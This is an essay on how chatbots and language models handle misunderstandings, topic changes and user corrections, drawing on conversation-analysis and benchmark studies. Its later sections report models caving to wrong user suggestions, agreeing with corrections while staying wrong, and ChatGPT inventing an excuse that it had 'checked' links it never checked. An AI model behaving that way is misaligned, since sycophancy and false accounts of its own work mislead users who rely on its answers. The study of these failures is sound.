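The customer may want to drop the question about the date, the booking or the whole call, and the clerk's next reply has to allow for all three. Asking for the date again would treat the question as still open, though the customer has just refused to answer it. Saying "Goodbye" would treat the whole conversation as over and leave no room for the refund. Asking "Do you mean the date, the booking or the call?" would cover every case, but the customer has just declined to answer a question and would now face another.

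The clerk could say, "All right, I won't book anything," and then pause. This accepts the refusal and shows how the clerk understood it, so a customer who meant something else can say, "No, I still want to go, I just don't need a return." It also gives the customer a chance to raise anything not yet mentioned, which "Forget it" did not. A customer with nothing to add can reply, "O.K., thanks," and the two can say goodbye. The clerk may also ask, "Is there anything else?", which makes the invitation clearer but calls for another answer.

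On the telephone, the clerk soon learns which of these the customer meant, because the customer speaks or hangs up. The clerk has less evidence in a text chat. Schegloff and Sacks worked largely from telephone calls, and they limit their account to conversations that end a period of talk. People who share a living room, an office or a car can fall silent and start talking again later with no goodbye or greeting, and nobody takes offence. A chat window that stays open all afternoon may be more like the shared office than the telephone call. If the customer types nothing after "All right, I won't book anything", they may be angry, they may have finished, or they may be away from the screen.

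## Why did chatbots with fixed scripts break down?

Long before customer-service chatbots, Xerox tried to build a machine that would respond to what its users did. Its photocopiers had many functions, but customers could work out only a few. According to Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, the company tried more detailed instructions, but these tended to overwhelm people, so it turned to "expert help systems" that would communicate with the user. Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied videotapes of people using one of these systems for the first time in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a report that became a book in 1987.

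### A photocopier with a plan

The help system asked the user a few questions about the job, such as whether the original was bound. It used the answers to select a plan, then showed the instructions on a screen one step at a time. Sensors detected some of the user's actions, including opening a cover or pressing "Start". After each detected action, the program worked backwards from the end of the plan to find the step the user still had to take, so it could skip instructions the user had already followed.

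Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs, and they told each other what they thought was happening. The machine could not detect this talk. One pair wanted five copies of a bound document, and the plan required them to make a single loose master copy first. When one sheet came out, they noticed that four were missing, and one asked, "What do we do then?" The screen went on showing the next step because the machine was in the state the plan called for.

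Users could also misinterpret a change in the display. One instruction told them to slide a small cover to the left, but several people closed the larger unit that held it instead. This undid an earlier step, so the program went back to the instructions for opening the unit. One pair took the new display as a sign that they had done the right thing. Another pair recognised the earlier instructions, said "We did that" about each one, and tried changing the job description. This took them to a different screen, so when they pressed "Help", they got help with that screen.

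A person who repeats an instruction usually wants the listener to do the step again or do it differently, and users understood the copier's repeated instructions the same way. But the copier repeated an instruction because the user had unknowingly undone a step, which Suchman notes does not happen in conversation.

Some users tried to deceive the machine. One pair had already made their master copy when the system told them to make it again. "Maybe it'll think we're done," one said, as she lifted the unit and put it down. The trick failed, and they got past this step only by changing their answer to say the document was not bound.

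Suchman calls the machine's insensitivity to circumstances "a central design resource, and a fundamental limitation". The program often needed to detect only a few states to look responsive. In one recording, the screen changed by coincidence to a picture of a part just as a user asked where it was.

### How an intent-based chatbot chooses a reply

An intent-based chatbot takes words as its input, so the user can at least type "We did that." The chatbot then deals with the message in four steps:

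1. A classifier gives each intent on the chatbot's list a confidence score for the message.
2. If the highest score is below a threshold, the chatbot sends a fallback reply such as "I didn't understand." Otherwise it acts on the intent with that score.
3. It asks for any details that the intent requires. A flight booking needs a destination and dates, for example.
4. It puts the details into a template, a reply that the developers have written with gaps in it.

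The classifier estimates p(i | m), its confidence that message m expresses intent i. The chatbot acts on the intent with the largest p(i | m) if that value is at least a threshold τ. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) follows the common practice of defining a breakdown as a message for which every intent scores below τ. *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) also counts cases where the chatbot picks the wrong intent. Raising τ makes the chatbot reject more messages that it could have handled, and lowering τ makes it act on the wrong intent more often.

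Suppose that τ is 0.6 and that the airline's chatbot has stored Leipzig as the destination and asked for the return date. If it finds no date in the reply, it runs the classifier.

- (B) "Do you allow cats in the cabin?" If the list has no intent for pets, the word "cabin" may give cabin baggage a score of 0.7, and the customer learns the maximum size of a bag. At 0.4, the customer gets the fallback. If the developers did think of pets, the template may answer the question well, but the chatbot returns to the date only if they also wrote a rule for that.
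- (C) "No, I said Leeds, not Leipzig." The two cities may give a high score to the intent for booking a flight, in which case the chatbot starts a new booking and loses the outbound date. Or a rule may treat "No" as a refusal of the return flight, and the chatbot goes on to sell a single to Leipzig. To prevent this, the developers need a rule for changing the destination that works at every later step.
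- (E) "I can't do this. My father has just died." The first sentence resembles requests for technical help, so the chatbot may explain how to reload the page. If no intent reaches 0.6, it asks a bereaved customer to rephrase.

Developers can add intents for pets, corrections and bereavement, and large customer-service chatbots may have several thousand intents, according to Følstad and colleagues. Developers can also make chatbots better at detecting requests that match none of their intents. But adding intents does little to help with a message that makes sense only together with an earlier one.

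### Three months of a bank's chatbot

Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, studied real customers' conversations with such a chatbot. A Taiwanese digital bank ran it on Facebook Messenger to give general information on subjects such as exchange rates, credit cards and housing loans. From a log covering May to July 2017, the final analysis used 17,136 exchanges (one user input and one reply each) with 1,685 users. Two researchers coded the log line by line for "non-progress", meaning exchanges in which the chatbot recognised no intent or the wrong one and the conversation could not move on.

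Conversations with the chatbot failed to progress in 9.4% of exchanges, mostly when users typed their messages. Typed messages failed 25% of the time, compared with 0.4% when users clicked a button or a suggested reply, which they did in 63.5% of exchanges. Even typing the exact words on a button could fail if the user added a question mark.

In 88% of the failures, the user's message fit the script at that point, but the classifier misclassified it because of its wording. In the other 12%, the user went off script, and Li and colleagues divide these failures into five types.

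| What the user was doing | Wrong intent | No intent | What users tended to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending expected content | 43.0% | 45.2% | Many different things |
| Explaining an earlier message further | 1.6% | 2.5% | Drop the subject for a while if the chatbot chose a wrong intent, leave if it found none |
| Sending an unfinished message | 0.8% | 2.5% | Add words |
| Finishing an unfinished message | 0.7% | 1.1% | Often leave, especially if the chatbot found no intent |
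| Staying on a topic that the chatbot had left | 0.4% | 1.3% | Repeat the message or leave |
| Restarting the subject | 0.4% | 0.4% | Repeat the message |

The percentages are shares of all 1,607 failures. Reply (C) belongs with the users who stayed on an earlier topic. In Li and colleagues' example, a user signing up for exchange-rate alerts tries to correct an answer after the chatbot has moved on to its next question. Reply (E) would probably not appear in the table, because Li and colleagues excluded messages outside the bank's service, such as small talk. Such messages made up 5.5% of exchanges in an earlier version of the data.

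After a failure, users gave up on the subject or the chatbot 65% of the time and tried again 35% of the time. They dropped the subject temporarily in 27.2% of cases, and in 17.6% they abandoned the chatbot, which Li and colleagues define as staying away for more than ten days. The most common way of trying again was rephrasing, at 8.8%. Others added words, removed words or sent the same message again.

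Off-script turns were more likely than expected ones to end in abandonment. When users added an explanation or finished a message and the chatbot recognised no intent, more than half of them left. This was probably because they had already clarified their meaning, as the fallback asked, but the chatbot read the addition without the message it belonged to. However, there were only about 18 such cases (1.1% of 1,607), and someone with a single question about a credit card may have had no reason to return within ten days.

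Users sometimes stayed longer when the chatbot guessed their meaning wrongly than when it admitted failure. Those who added an explanation were about half as likely to leave after a wrong guess as when the chatbot recognised nothing. Those who tried to restart were twice as likely to leave after a wrong guess.

About 15% of users abandoned the chatbot after a first failure, and 26% of those who had a second failure in a row left at that point. In their last session, users more often finished by rewording a message than by changing the subject, so a customer who is rewording a message for the second time may be about to leave. Li and colleagues recommend that a chatbot wait until the user has stopped typing, read several messages together, and offer a clear way to undo a message or start again.

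### Rephrasing over dinner

Voice assistants had the same difficulty in people's homes. In *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018) gave each of five households an Amazon Echo, a speaker that responds to requests beginning with "Alexa", for a month. A separate recorder saved the minute before each use and at least a minute after it, producing more than six hours of audio with 883 requests.

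The paper follows one family through a Mother's Day dinner. The mother, Susan, asks Alexa to play a music quiz called Beat the Intro while both parents are telling their son to eat the "orange stuff", "green stuff" and "brown stuff" on his plate. The others fit their remarks into the pause that speakers leave after "Alexa", and they often fall silent so the device can pick up the request. When the device does nothing for five seconds, the daughter, Emma, says, "She didn't like that."

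Later the family wants a different quiz. Susan says, "Set us a family quiz," and the device replies that it can't find the answer to the question it heard, though she hadn't asked one. Emma tries the command without "us" and gets much the same reply. Her brother adds "please", and the device says it couldn't understand the question. Their father, Carl, tries "family quiz" and then "enable family quiz". Finally the device asks whether they want to enable Neil Family Quiz, and Susan shouts, "YES!"

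Porcheron and colleagues think the device probably did not recognise "set" as a command for opening the quiz the family wanted. Three people kept using the word because nothing in the device's replies identified it as the problem, and the reference to a question could even have led them to look in the wrong place. The family did all the repair work by guessing. Porcheron and colleagues conclude that "conversational" is a misleading name for such devices. Their examples come from one household in its second week or so with the device, and practised users may learn which commands work.

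### Telling the user what to fix

In each of these systems, the user's message was what conversation analysts call the trouble source, and the reply did not help the user find the trouble in it. The copier gave no sign that anything was wrong. The bank's chatbot fell back on asking users to rephrase, even when their wording was fine and the problem was its failure to connect two messages. The Echo's replies changed between attempts without becoming more specific.

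A chatbot's fixed fallback message leaves users to work out what went wrong and how the classifier interprets their words. A person who says "Sorry?" is also being vague, but can follow up with "Who?" or "You mean Leeds?" and use the original turn to interpret the answer.

Ashktorab and colleagues compared eight ways for a chatbot to respond to such a breakdown. In their banking example, a customer asks to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a card. It can then:

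- answer its best guess as if nothing were wrong;
- say that it did not understand and repeat its opening prompt;
- ask whether its best guess is right;
- offer a list of likely intents, with "none of the above" at the end;
- pass the customer to a person;
- highlight the words in the customer's message that led to its guess;
- name those words in a question that asks the customer to confirm the guess;
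- point out the words that it did not recognise.

The researchers showed pairs of these conversations to 203 people recruited online, who chose the one they preferred and gave a reason. The conversations were also about shopping and travel, and in half of them the customer's second attempt failed too. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a score for each response from the 1,624 choices. In this model, the chance that people prefer response A to response B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores.

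The list of options beat all seven alternatives. People said it was quick, saved typing and kept them within what the chatbot could do, and some valued "none of the above" as a way out. Pointing out unrecognised words came second. Participants said it helped them rephrase, and one said such explanations teach you how to speak to the bot. Passing the customer to a person ranked last when the second attempt worked, but second when it failed.

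The popular responses resemble how people repair each other's talk. Pointing to an unrecognised word is close to asking "Who?", and each option on the list is like "She had a boy?", which the other person only has to confirm. Asking about a single best guess is the closest match to that last example, but it did not do well. The guess was always wrong in these conversations, so the question used up one of the customer's turns. The list may also have had an unfair advantage, since Ashktorab and colleagues note that a real chatbot's options may not include the right one.

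Companies have not necessarily adopted the responses that people prefer. In *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*, Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023) examined 100 real conversations with a Dutch public transport organisation's chatbot from the first half of 2021 and found breakdowns in 69. In its 117 attempted repairs, the chatbot offered or made a transfer to a person 57 times, asked the customer to repeat or rephrase 31 times, and presented options only 8 times.

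The most common problem in the content of customers' messages was too much information. One customer explained that an aunt and a friend had developed symptoms and that one of them was waiting for a test, before asking to move a youth ticket to the next day. A human clerk would want most of those details. When the chatbot asked customers to rephrase, it added that it understood "short and concise questions the best". This told customers what to change, but following this advice meant leaving out the reason for the request.

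Braggaar and colleagues then showed 150 people screenshots of invented conversations with three of these repairs. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.57 for transferring the user to a person, 5.28 for offering options and 5.02 for asking the user to repeat, and opinions of the company followed the same order. The difference in trust disappeared when they controlled for participants' ages, and satisfaction did not differ reliably. Every conversation ended with the problem solved, which may have made a request to repeat seem less annoying than it is. Even so, only 17% of participants ranked it first, while just over 40% chose each of the other two.

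### Where fixed scripts stand now

In November 2024, Følstad and colleagues still described customer-service chatbots as "overwhelmingly" intent-based. The source they cite dates from 2021, and they add that companies were gradually adopting language models, so the share has probably fallen. Fixed scripts have an advantage for a bank or an insurer because staff can check every answer before a customer sees it, while a language model can make up facts or contradict company policy.

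An online experiment also measured how a single breakdown affects trust. In it, 257 people each did three tasks with a prototype chatbot for banking and insurance, which failed on the first, second or third task or not at all. People's trust in the chatbot for a particular task fell after a failure and recovered once it completed the next task. The more recent the failure, the lower their overall trust at the end. This matters for chatbots that lose the customer at the last step, when no later success can make up for it. The importance of the task made no difference to the final ratings, but participants were working through set scenarios and had none of their own money at risk.

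Følstad and colleagues expect language models to make chatbots much more flexible without putting an end to breakdowns.

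## Do language models notice a sudden change of subject?

Unlike an intent-based chatbot with its fallback reply, a language model can write a fluent answer to almost any message, so it rarely tells the user that it has not understood. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models did far less than people to check for mutual understanding, and tended to carry on as if it were already there.

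A language model normally receives the whole conversation with each new message, and it needs this history to interpret phrases like "the morning one". But when a user pivots, which means moving to a new topic instead of refining the current one, the history can mislead the model. The model may use material from earlier turns that the pivot has made irrelevant (over-carry) and give a reply that reads well but answers the wrong question.

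### Splicing two conversations together

People often drift from one subject to the next, so in *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) created clear changes of subject by joining the start of one conversation to the start of another. The first message from the second conversation is a pivot, and every other message is a refinement. They made 625 of these conversations from questions and answers about Wikipedia subjects, and 330 from casual chat between people with different personas.

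Ten language models received the same instructions. For each user message after the first, the model had to write a short reply, label the message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the earlier messages relevant to it.

Sinha and colleagues scored the labels with F1, a standard measure that combines precision (P), the share of a model's pivot labels that are right, and recall (R), the share of real pivots that it finds. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect score is 1. If there are 16 pivots and a model labels 10 messages as pivots, 8 of them correctly, then P is 8/10, R is 8/16, and F1 is about 0.62. Pivots are rare, so a model that called every message a refinement would usually be right, but it would find no pivots and score 0.

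They scored the lists with the over-carry rate:

OC = (1/|I|) × Σ_{t ∈ I} 1{|Ĝ_t| > 0}

Here I is the set of pivots, and Ĝ_t is the list of earlier messages that the model picked as relevant at pivot t. The term inside the sum is 1 if Ĝ_t is non-empty and 0 otherwise, so OC is the share of pivots at which the model picked at least one earlier message. The correct list is always empty, because everything before the pivot comes from another conversation.

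| Model | Pivot F1, questions | Over-carry, questions | Pivot F1, chat | Over-carry, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3% | 0.763 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6% | 0.703 | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.4% | 0.713 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2% | 0.618 | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 88.2% | 0.548 | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 | 44.6% | 0.812 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.546 | 78.1% | 0.634 | 95.7% |
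| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.373 | 2.9% | 0.497 | 20.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.2% | 0.486 | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.214 | 75.6% | 0.295 | 99.1% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it replies), was nearly perfect on questions but much weaker on chat. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a new question usually introduces new names, while one piece of small talk sounds much like another. They also suspect that training for friendly conversation teaches models to continue the current thread, but they did not test either explanation.

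Some models labelled the pivot correctly but still treated earlier messages as relevant. GPT-4o mini had the highest pivot F1 of all ten models in chat, yet it picked earlier messages as relevant at every pivot. Some of this may be reasonable behaviour that the test counts as an error. When a real user changes the subject, what they said earlier may still matter, whereas in the spliced chats a different person takes over.

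Phi-4 hardly ever over-carried on questions, but its F1 for pivots was poor, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to missed pivots. Its F1 for refinements was also low, at 0.731, and there were too few missed pivots to lower it that much. Phi-4 must also have labelled many refinements as pivots. An agent that did this while taking a booking would repeatedly treat the customer's details as a new request.

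Sinha and colleagues measured which messages a model treated as relevant. They did not score its replies, so their results don't show how often an irrelevant message made a reply worse.

### Late pivots and warning phrases

In another version of the test, Sinha and colleagues placed the pivot anywhere from the second user message to the twentieth. Most models' pivot F1 fell as the pivot came later, steeply for ordinary models and more gradually for reasoning models. The over-carry rate showed no clear trend. Part of the fall in F1 may come from the measure, since a longer conversation gives a model more chances to mistake a refinement for a pivot. But GPT-4o also found a smaller share of the late pivots. An agent may therefore be more likely to miss a change of subject after twenty messages than after two.

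Signalling the change of subject with a phrase such as "switching gears" or "on a different note" raised the pivot F1 of all ten models in both kinds of conversation. In chat, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.548 to 0.774 and o3 from 0.763 to 0.861. The phrases did less to make models drop old material. In chat, o3's over-carry rate fell from 31% to 18%, but Llama's only fell from 95% to 93%, so Llama got better at recognising the change of subject but barely better at dropping old material. Users also can't be relied on to supply such a phrase.

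### Do newer models do better?

All ten of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested several 2026 models on a related problem. It took tasks with answers that a program can check, such as school maths problems, and built a conversation leading up to each one. In these conversations, a simulated user adds details, revises them, or switches to a related task that shares some of the same details, as when someone finds a restaurant and then wants to book it.

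OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 99% of the maths problems when each came in a single message, 97% when the user revised details twice along the way, and 87.5% when the user switched tasks twice. With two additions, two revisions and two switches, it solved 80.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 82% under the same conditions. On web searches, GPT 5.5 fell only from 65% to 62% after two switches, but to 46% when the user gave the details piece by piece.

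Tack and colleagues then tested separately whether models notice a switch and whether they act on it. In the maths conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 after every turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 89% of the time with one switch and 82% with two, compared with at least 96% for additions and revisions. In a database task, they gave GPT 5.5 a correct statement of the user's current request at every turn. This raised its accuracy after two switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. So the earlier conversation can lower a model's accuracy even when the model is told what the user currently wants.

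In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants, and found that 36.4% of the messages after the first could stand on their own. GPT-5.2 then wrote replies for 150 of these conversations, and a second language model looked for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. It found them in 14.3% of the replies and 39.3% of the conversations. The researchers checked only some of these cases by hand.

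Most often, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. In an example from the same work, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for mapping complicated data, and later types "use t-SNE instead". The model writes code for t-SNE, a different method, but keeps a setting from the UMAP code, which causes a bug. The program looks right, so the user may not notice the error for some time.

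To test whether the conversation's length caused the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 errors in the three most common categories disappeared. Since the user's messages were still there, the model's own earlier replies had caused the errors.

Over-carry can also happen across conversations when an assistant stores facts about its user. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of assistants with this kind of memory, includes checks for it. In one example of what to avoid, a user asks about buying a car and the assistant lectures them about an upcoming presentation because it has their schedule in memory.

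Users of voice assistants can also change course while the assistant is still talking. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice models on interruptions and other aspects of taking turns. It checked whether a model did the right thing when interrupted, such as falling silent, and whether what it said afterwards took the interruption into account. The models were weak at taking the interruption into account.

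### When a request arrives in pieces

Earlier turns can mislead a model even if the user never changes the subject. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026; first released May 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one maths problem, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting has assumed that nothing melts. The correct answer is five hours, but the wrong one stays in the conversation, where it can mislead the model.

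Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into one message brought performance back to 95% of the original level, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models also became less consistent. When each conversation was run ten times, the gap between a model's good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled, while the good runs were only about 16% worse.

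They blame the loss partly on answering too soon. In the maths and programming tasks, models scored 30.9 out of 100 on average when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because some problems may both invite an early answer and be harder. But later attempts also grew longer, which suggests that models kept patching an old answer when they should have started again.

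*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes what these results show about the models' abilities. It argues that the simulated users were unusually passive, letting wrong assumptions stand where a real person might object, and that the models mainly misread what such users meant. Rewriting the users' messages to make their meaning explicit recovered much of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues report that their simulated user seldom corrected the model, but they expect real conversations to go worse than the simulated ones, because real users also misunderstand things, get frustrated and give up.

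Later tests found that models still lose accuracy when a request comes in pieces, though less than before. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with newer models in early 2026, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.137 lower when the request came in pieces, and Grok 4.5 scored 0.164 lower.

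They also replaced all the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had them rewrite the final answer. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most on tasks that call other software and hurt on programming tasks, where a model may need its earlier code. Deleting everything the agent has said is therefore a poor general fix. Training may work better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught five models to wait until they had all the details and then answer as they would a single message, which closed most of the gap. It did not address users who change their minds or switch subjects.

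### The cat and the booking

If an airline customer is asked for a return date and replies, "Do you allow cats in the cabin?", a language model could ignore the question about cats or lose track of the booking.

If the agent treats the message as a refinement of the booking, it ignores the cat. It might take "cabin" to mean the class of travel and reply, "Yes, I can book you an economy cabin on the way back. What date suits you?" Current models will probably seldom misread a question this plain. A likelier error is to answer the question about cats correctly but keep the fare quoted earlier for a passenger without one. As with the three-hour answer about the snowballs, the agent gave the quote before it had all the details.

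A booking agent loses track of the booking if it follows a new subject too completely. Suppose the agent asks for a date, and the customer asks about the rules on cats, then the size of the carrier, then vaccinations, before typing, "OK, the 14th." The agent has to connect this date with a question it asked several messages earlier. Tack and colleagues found that models got worse at this sort of task as the conversation went on. On maths problems, four models did fairly well straight after a switch, but worse once the user had gone on to add or revise details. Their simulated user always finishes specifying one task before switching to another, so a customer who leaves the question about the date unanswered may be a harder case.

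Sinha and colleagues' measures don't fit this customer well. They acknowledge the general problem, noting that real users often pivot only in part. If the question about cats counts as a pivot, an agent gets the best possible over-carry score by treating nothing earlier as relevant. But the agent may need to remember the flight to answer the question, because the rules on animals can depend on the route, and it needs to remember the booking to know what to ask next.

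## Can users put a language model right by correcting it?

If an agent keeps an outdated fare or books the wrong city, the customer can object, as in reply (C): "No, I said Leeds, not Leipzig." A language model often apologises, but the apology doesn't show that it has fixed the mistake.

To fix a misunderstanding, the model has to find the words it misread, which may be several messages back, and look for another meaning. For example, "the morning one" might mean the outbound flight, not the return. The model also has to judge whether the objection is right. If a customer says the destination should be Leeds, the model should accept that, because customers know best where they want to go. But if a customer asks, "Shouldn't I get two free bags?", the model should check the airline's policy and stand by its answer if the policy supports it.

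### Challenging right and wrong answers

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested whether models stand by right answers and give up wrong ones. They gave five models 2,511 maths problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. One of the unsolvable problems says that Faye puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows and asks how many crayons she has. The researchers then challenged every answer in three separate ways:

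- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that ... is correct?", with the model's own answer filled in.
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The suggested answer, 36, was always wrong. The researchers picked it because it was a plausible size but not the answer to any of the solvable problems.

Before any challenge, the models got 85% to 98% of the solvable problems right, but they recognised only 18% to 45% of the unsolvable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, worked out that Faye had −96 crayons, where a person would probably have questioned the negative number. Some of the wrong replies mentioned that something was odd but still gave a number. A simple classifier, which was right about 75% of the time, found such a remark in 70% of Claude's wrong replies and 42% of Phi-4's.

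The table shows how often each model kept its answer when challenged. The ranges cover the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept, solvable problems | Wrong answers kept, unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | 73.1–76.7% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | 76.7–92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 43.0–48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 56.6–69.1% | 43.5–51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | About 40% (first two challenges) |

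Someone who thinks GPT-4o is wrong gains little by asking whether it is sure. When asked, it kept over 70% of its wrong answers on both kinds of problem, so if it keeps an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Phi-4 behaved similarly.

The distilled DeepSeek model, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, has the opposite problem. After "Are you sure?" it kept only 56.6% of its right answers to solvable problems. It corrected most of its wrong answers, but only 5% had been wrong. Questioning all 2,511 answers would lose about a thousand right answers and gain fewer than a hundred. But on the unsolvable problems, the challenges raised its score from 18% to 54% on average. Whether a challenge helps or harms therefore depends on whether the problem is solvable, which the user may not know.

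Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to what a user needs. It kept nearly all its right answers to solvable problems and gave up more than half of its wrong answers to unsolvable ones, though not always for something better. But when the user suggested 36, Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. The wording mattered most for Mistral 7B, which kept 92% of its right answers when the challenge named the answer, but only 64% after a bare "Are you sure?"

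A customer can't see which of these models is behind an airline's chat window, so no single way of challenging it is safe. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have both had several successors, which may do better. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested only maths, and their challenges contained no new facts. They call these challenges third-position repair, but a user who asks "Are you sure?" is questioning the model's answer, whereas a user who says "I said Leeds" is restating their own words. A model that ignores "Are you sure?" might still act on the restatement.

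### Does the model have to understand the correction?

Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that chatbots deal with trouble by using people's feedback, without understanding what went wrong. They start from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that communication doesn't require people to share thoughts, because each reader makes their own sense of a message. A chatbot has learned patterns from text that people wrote to communicate, and it uses them to continue the conversation so far. When something goes wrong, the user notices and writes a correction, which the chatbot then uses to produce its next reply.

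In one test of GPT-3.5, the user writes, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke," and the chatbot takes "it" to be the violin. The user corrects this in several ways. After "No, I did not mean the violin, the bottle broke", the chatbot describes the accident correctly. After "No, I did not mean that, the other thing broke", along with a mention of small pieces of glass, it apologises and says that it sounds like a bottle was dropped, although the user had dropped the violin. The chatbot seems to have relied on the mention of glass in the latest message without going back to the first one.

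In another test, the user asks whether 9791 is prime, and the chatbot wrongly says no. When the user asks "Are you sure?", it apologises and says the number is prime. When the user then asks "Are you now sure?", it goes back to its first answer. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot follows the direction the user's message implies, and that its successful repairs are "only accidentally correct".

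Some of the later results fit this account. The distilled DeepSeek model gave up many right answers merely because someone questioned them. Claude often took the number 36 from the user when the problem had no answer. GPT-4o doesn't fit, since it hardly ever changed a right answer to a solvable problem, whatever the user implied. The user's words also can't explain how DeepSeek corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems. None of the challenges contained the right answer, so the model must have worked it out.

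Pütz and Esposito could reply that a model can try a problem again without identifying what the user doubted. That is fair, but on matters of fact, a user mainly needs the model to check its answer properly. Pütz and Esposito also report that GPT-3.5 eventually settled on the right answer about 9791, and that their attempts to produce wrong answers through repair did not succeed on every topic.

The violin example is harder to answer, because only the user knows what broke and checking would not help. It shows that GPT-3.5 was unreliable, but it doesn't show that its correct replies were accidents. People misunderstand vague corrections too, and nobody concludes that they understood the clear ones by luck. The evidence is also limited to a few conversations that Pütz and Esposito wrote themselves to test one old model. Their practical advice holds either way. Users need to watch the output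 closely, and they are more likely to catch plausible nonsense if they expect it.

### How people correct chatbots in practice

For his master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) looked for users correcting ChatGPT in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with the chatbot through a free website in 2023 and 2024. He found 24 conversations in which a user kept objecting to an error over several messages, and analysed six closely. Users contradicted the chatbot, tested it with questions they already knew the answer to, suggested reasons for its mistakes ("did you hallucinate?") and complained.

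One user asks GPT-3.5 for a paragraph about Nancy B., a patient in a Canadian court case on the right to refuse treatment. The chatbot writes that she was sterilised without her consent. The user repeats the name of the case, gets the same story, and starts a new conversation. This time the chatbot describes Nancy B. as a 17-year-old whose parents refuse blood transfusions. The user explains that the case was about withdrawing care. The chatbot replies, "You are correct," and describes a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wants her feeding tube removed. When the user points out that she made the choice herself, the chatbot agrees again, then writes that she was in a coma and couldn't decide.

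The model gets the story right only after the user pastes in 175 words from a published account. Even then, its next paragraph still has her parents disagreeing with her, a detail left over from the wrong versions. Instead of arguing again, the user asks for a rewrite that leaves out the family.

In another conversation, the user quotes a hymn and the chatbot names the wrong one. The user twice says only that the answer is wrong, and each time the chatbot apologises and names another wrong hymn. The user then types the right title in capitals, but the chatbot rejects the correction, replying that the lyrics are not from that hymn.

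A chatbot's explanation of its answer can be as unreliable as the answer itself. A chatbot gives a user three dead links to a laptop support page. When the user complains, it replies that the link may have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked any link. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", meaning that a chatbot asked to account for itself produces something that reads like an account. Likewise, a customer who asks a booking agent why it chose Leipzig may get a reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

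Erdal found some of the conversations by searching for ones in which the chatbot apologised twice in a row, so the thesis shows what happens when users persist but not how often they do. For the thesis *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected 58 conversations that 45 people who were not AI experts had with GPT-3.5. People rephrased a request in 24% of the conversations and gave explicit feedback, including praise, in 26%. One person wanted a word like "tittered" but more nervous, and GPT-3.5 suggested "giggled" and "snickered". After rephrasing the request five times, the person ended with "ah well. thank you".

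The chatbot readily accepted corrections about the meaning of words. When one user asked why it said "coriander leaves" and not "cilantro", it apologised and agreed. It also thanked a user who pointed out that a bagel shop it had recommended was closed. Okada notes that such replies suggest a lasting change, although the correction is lost when the conversation ends.

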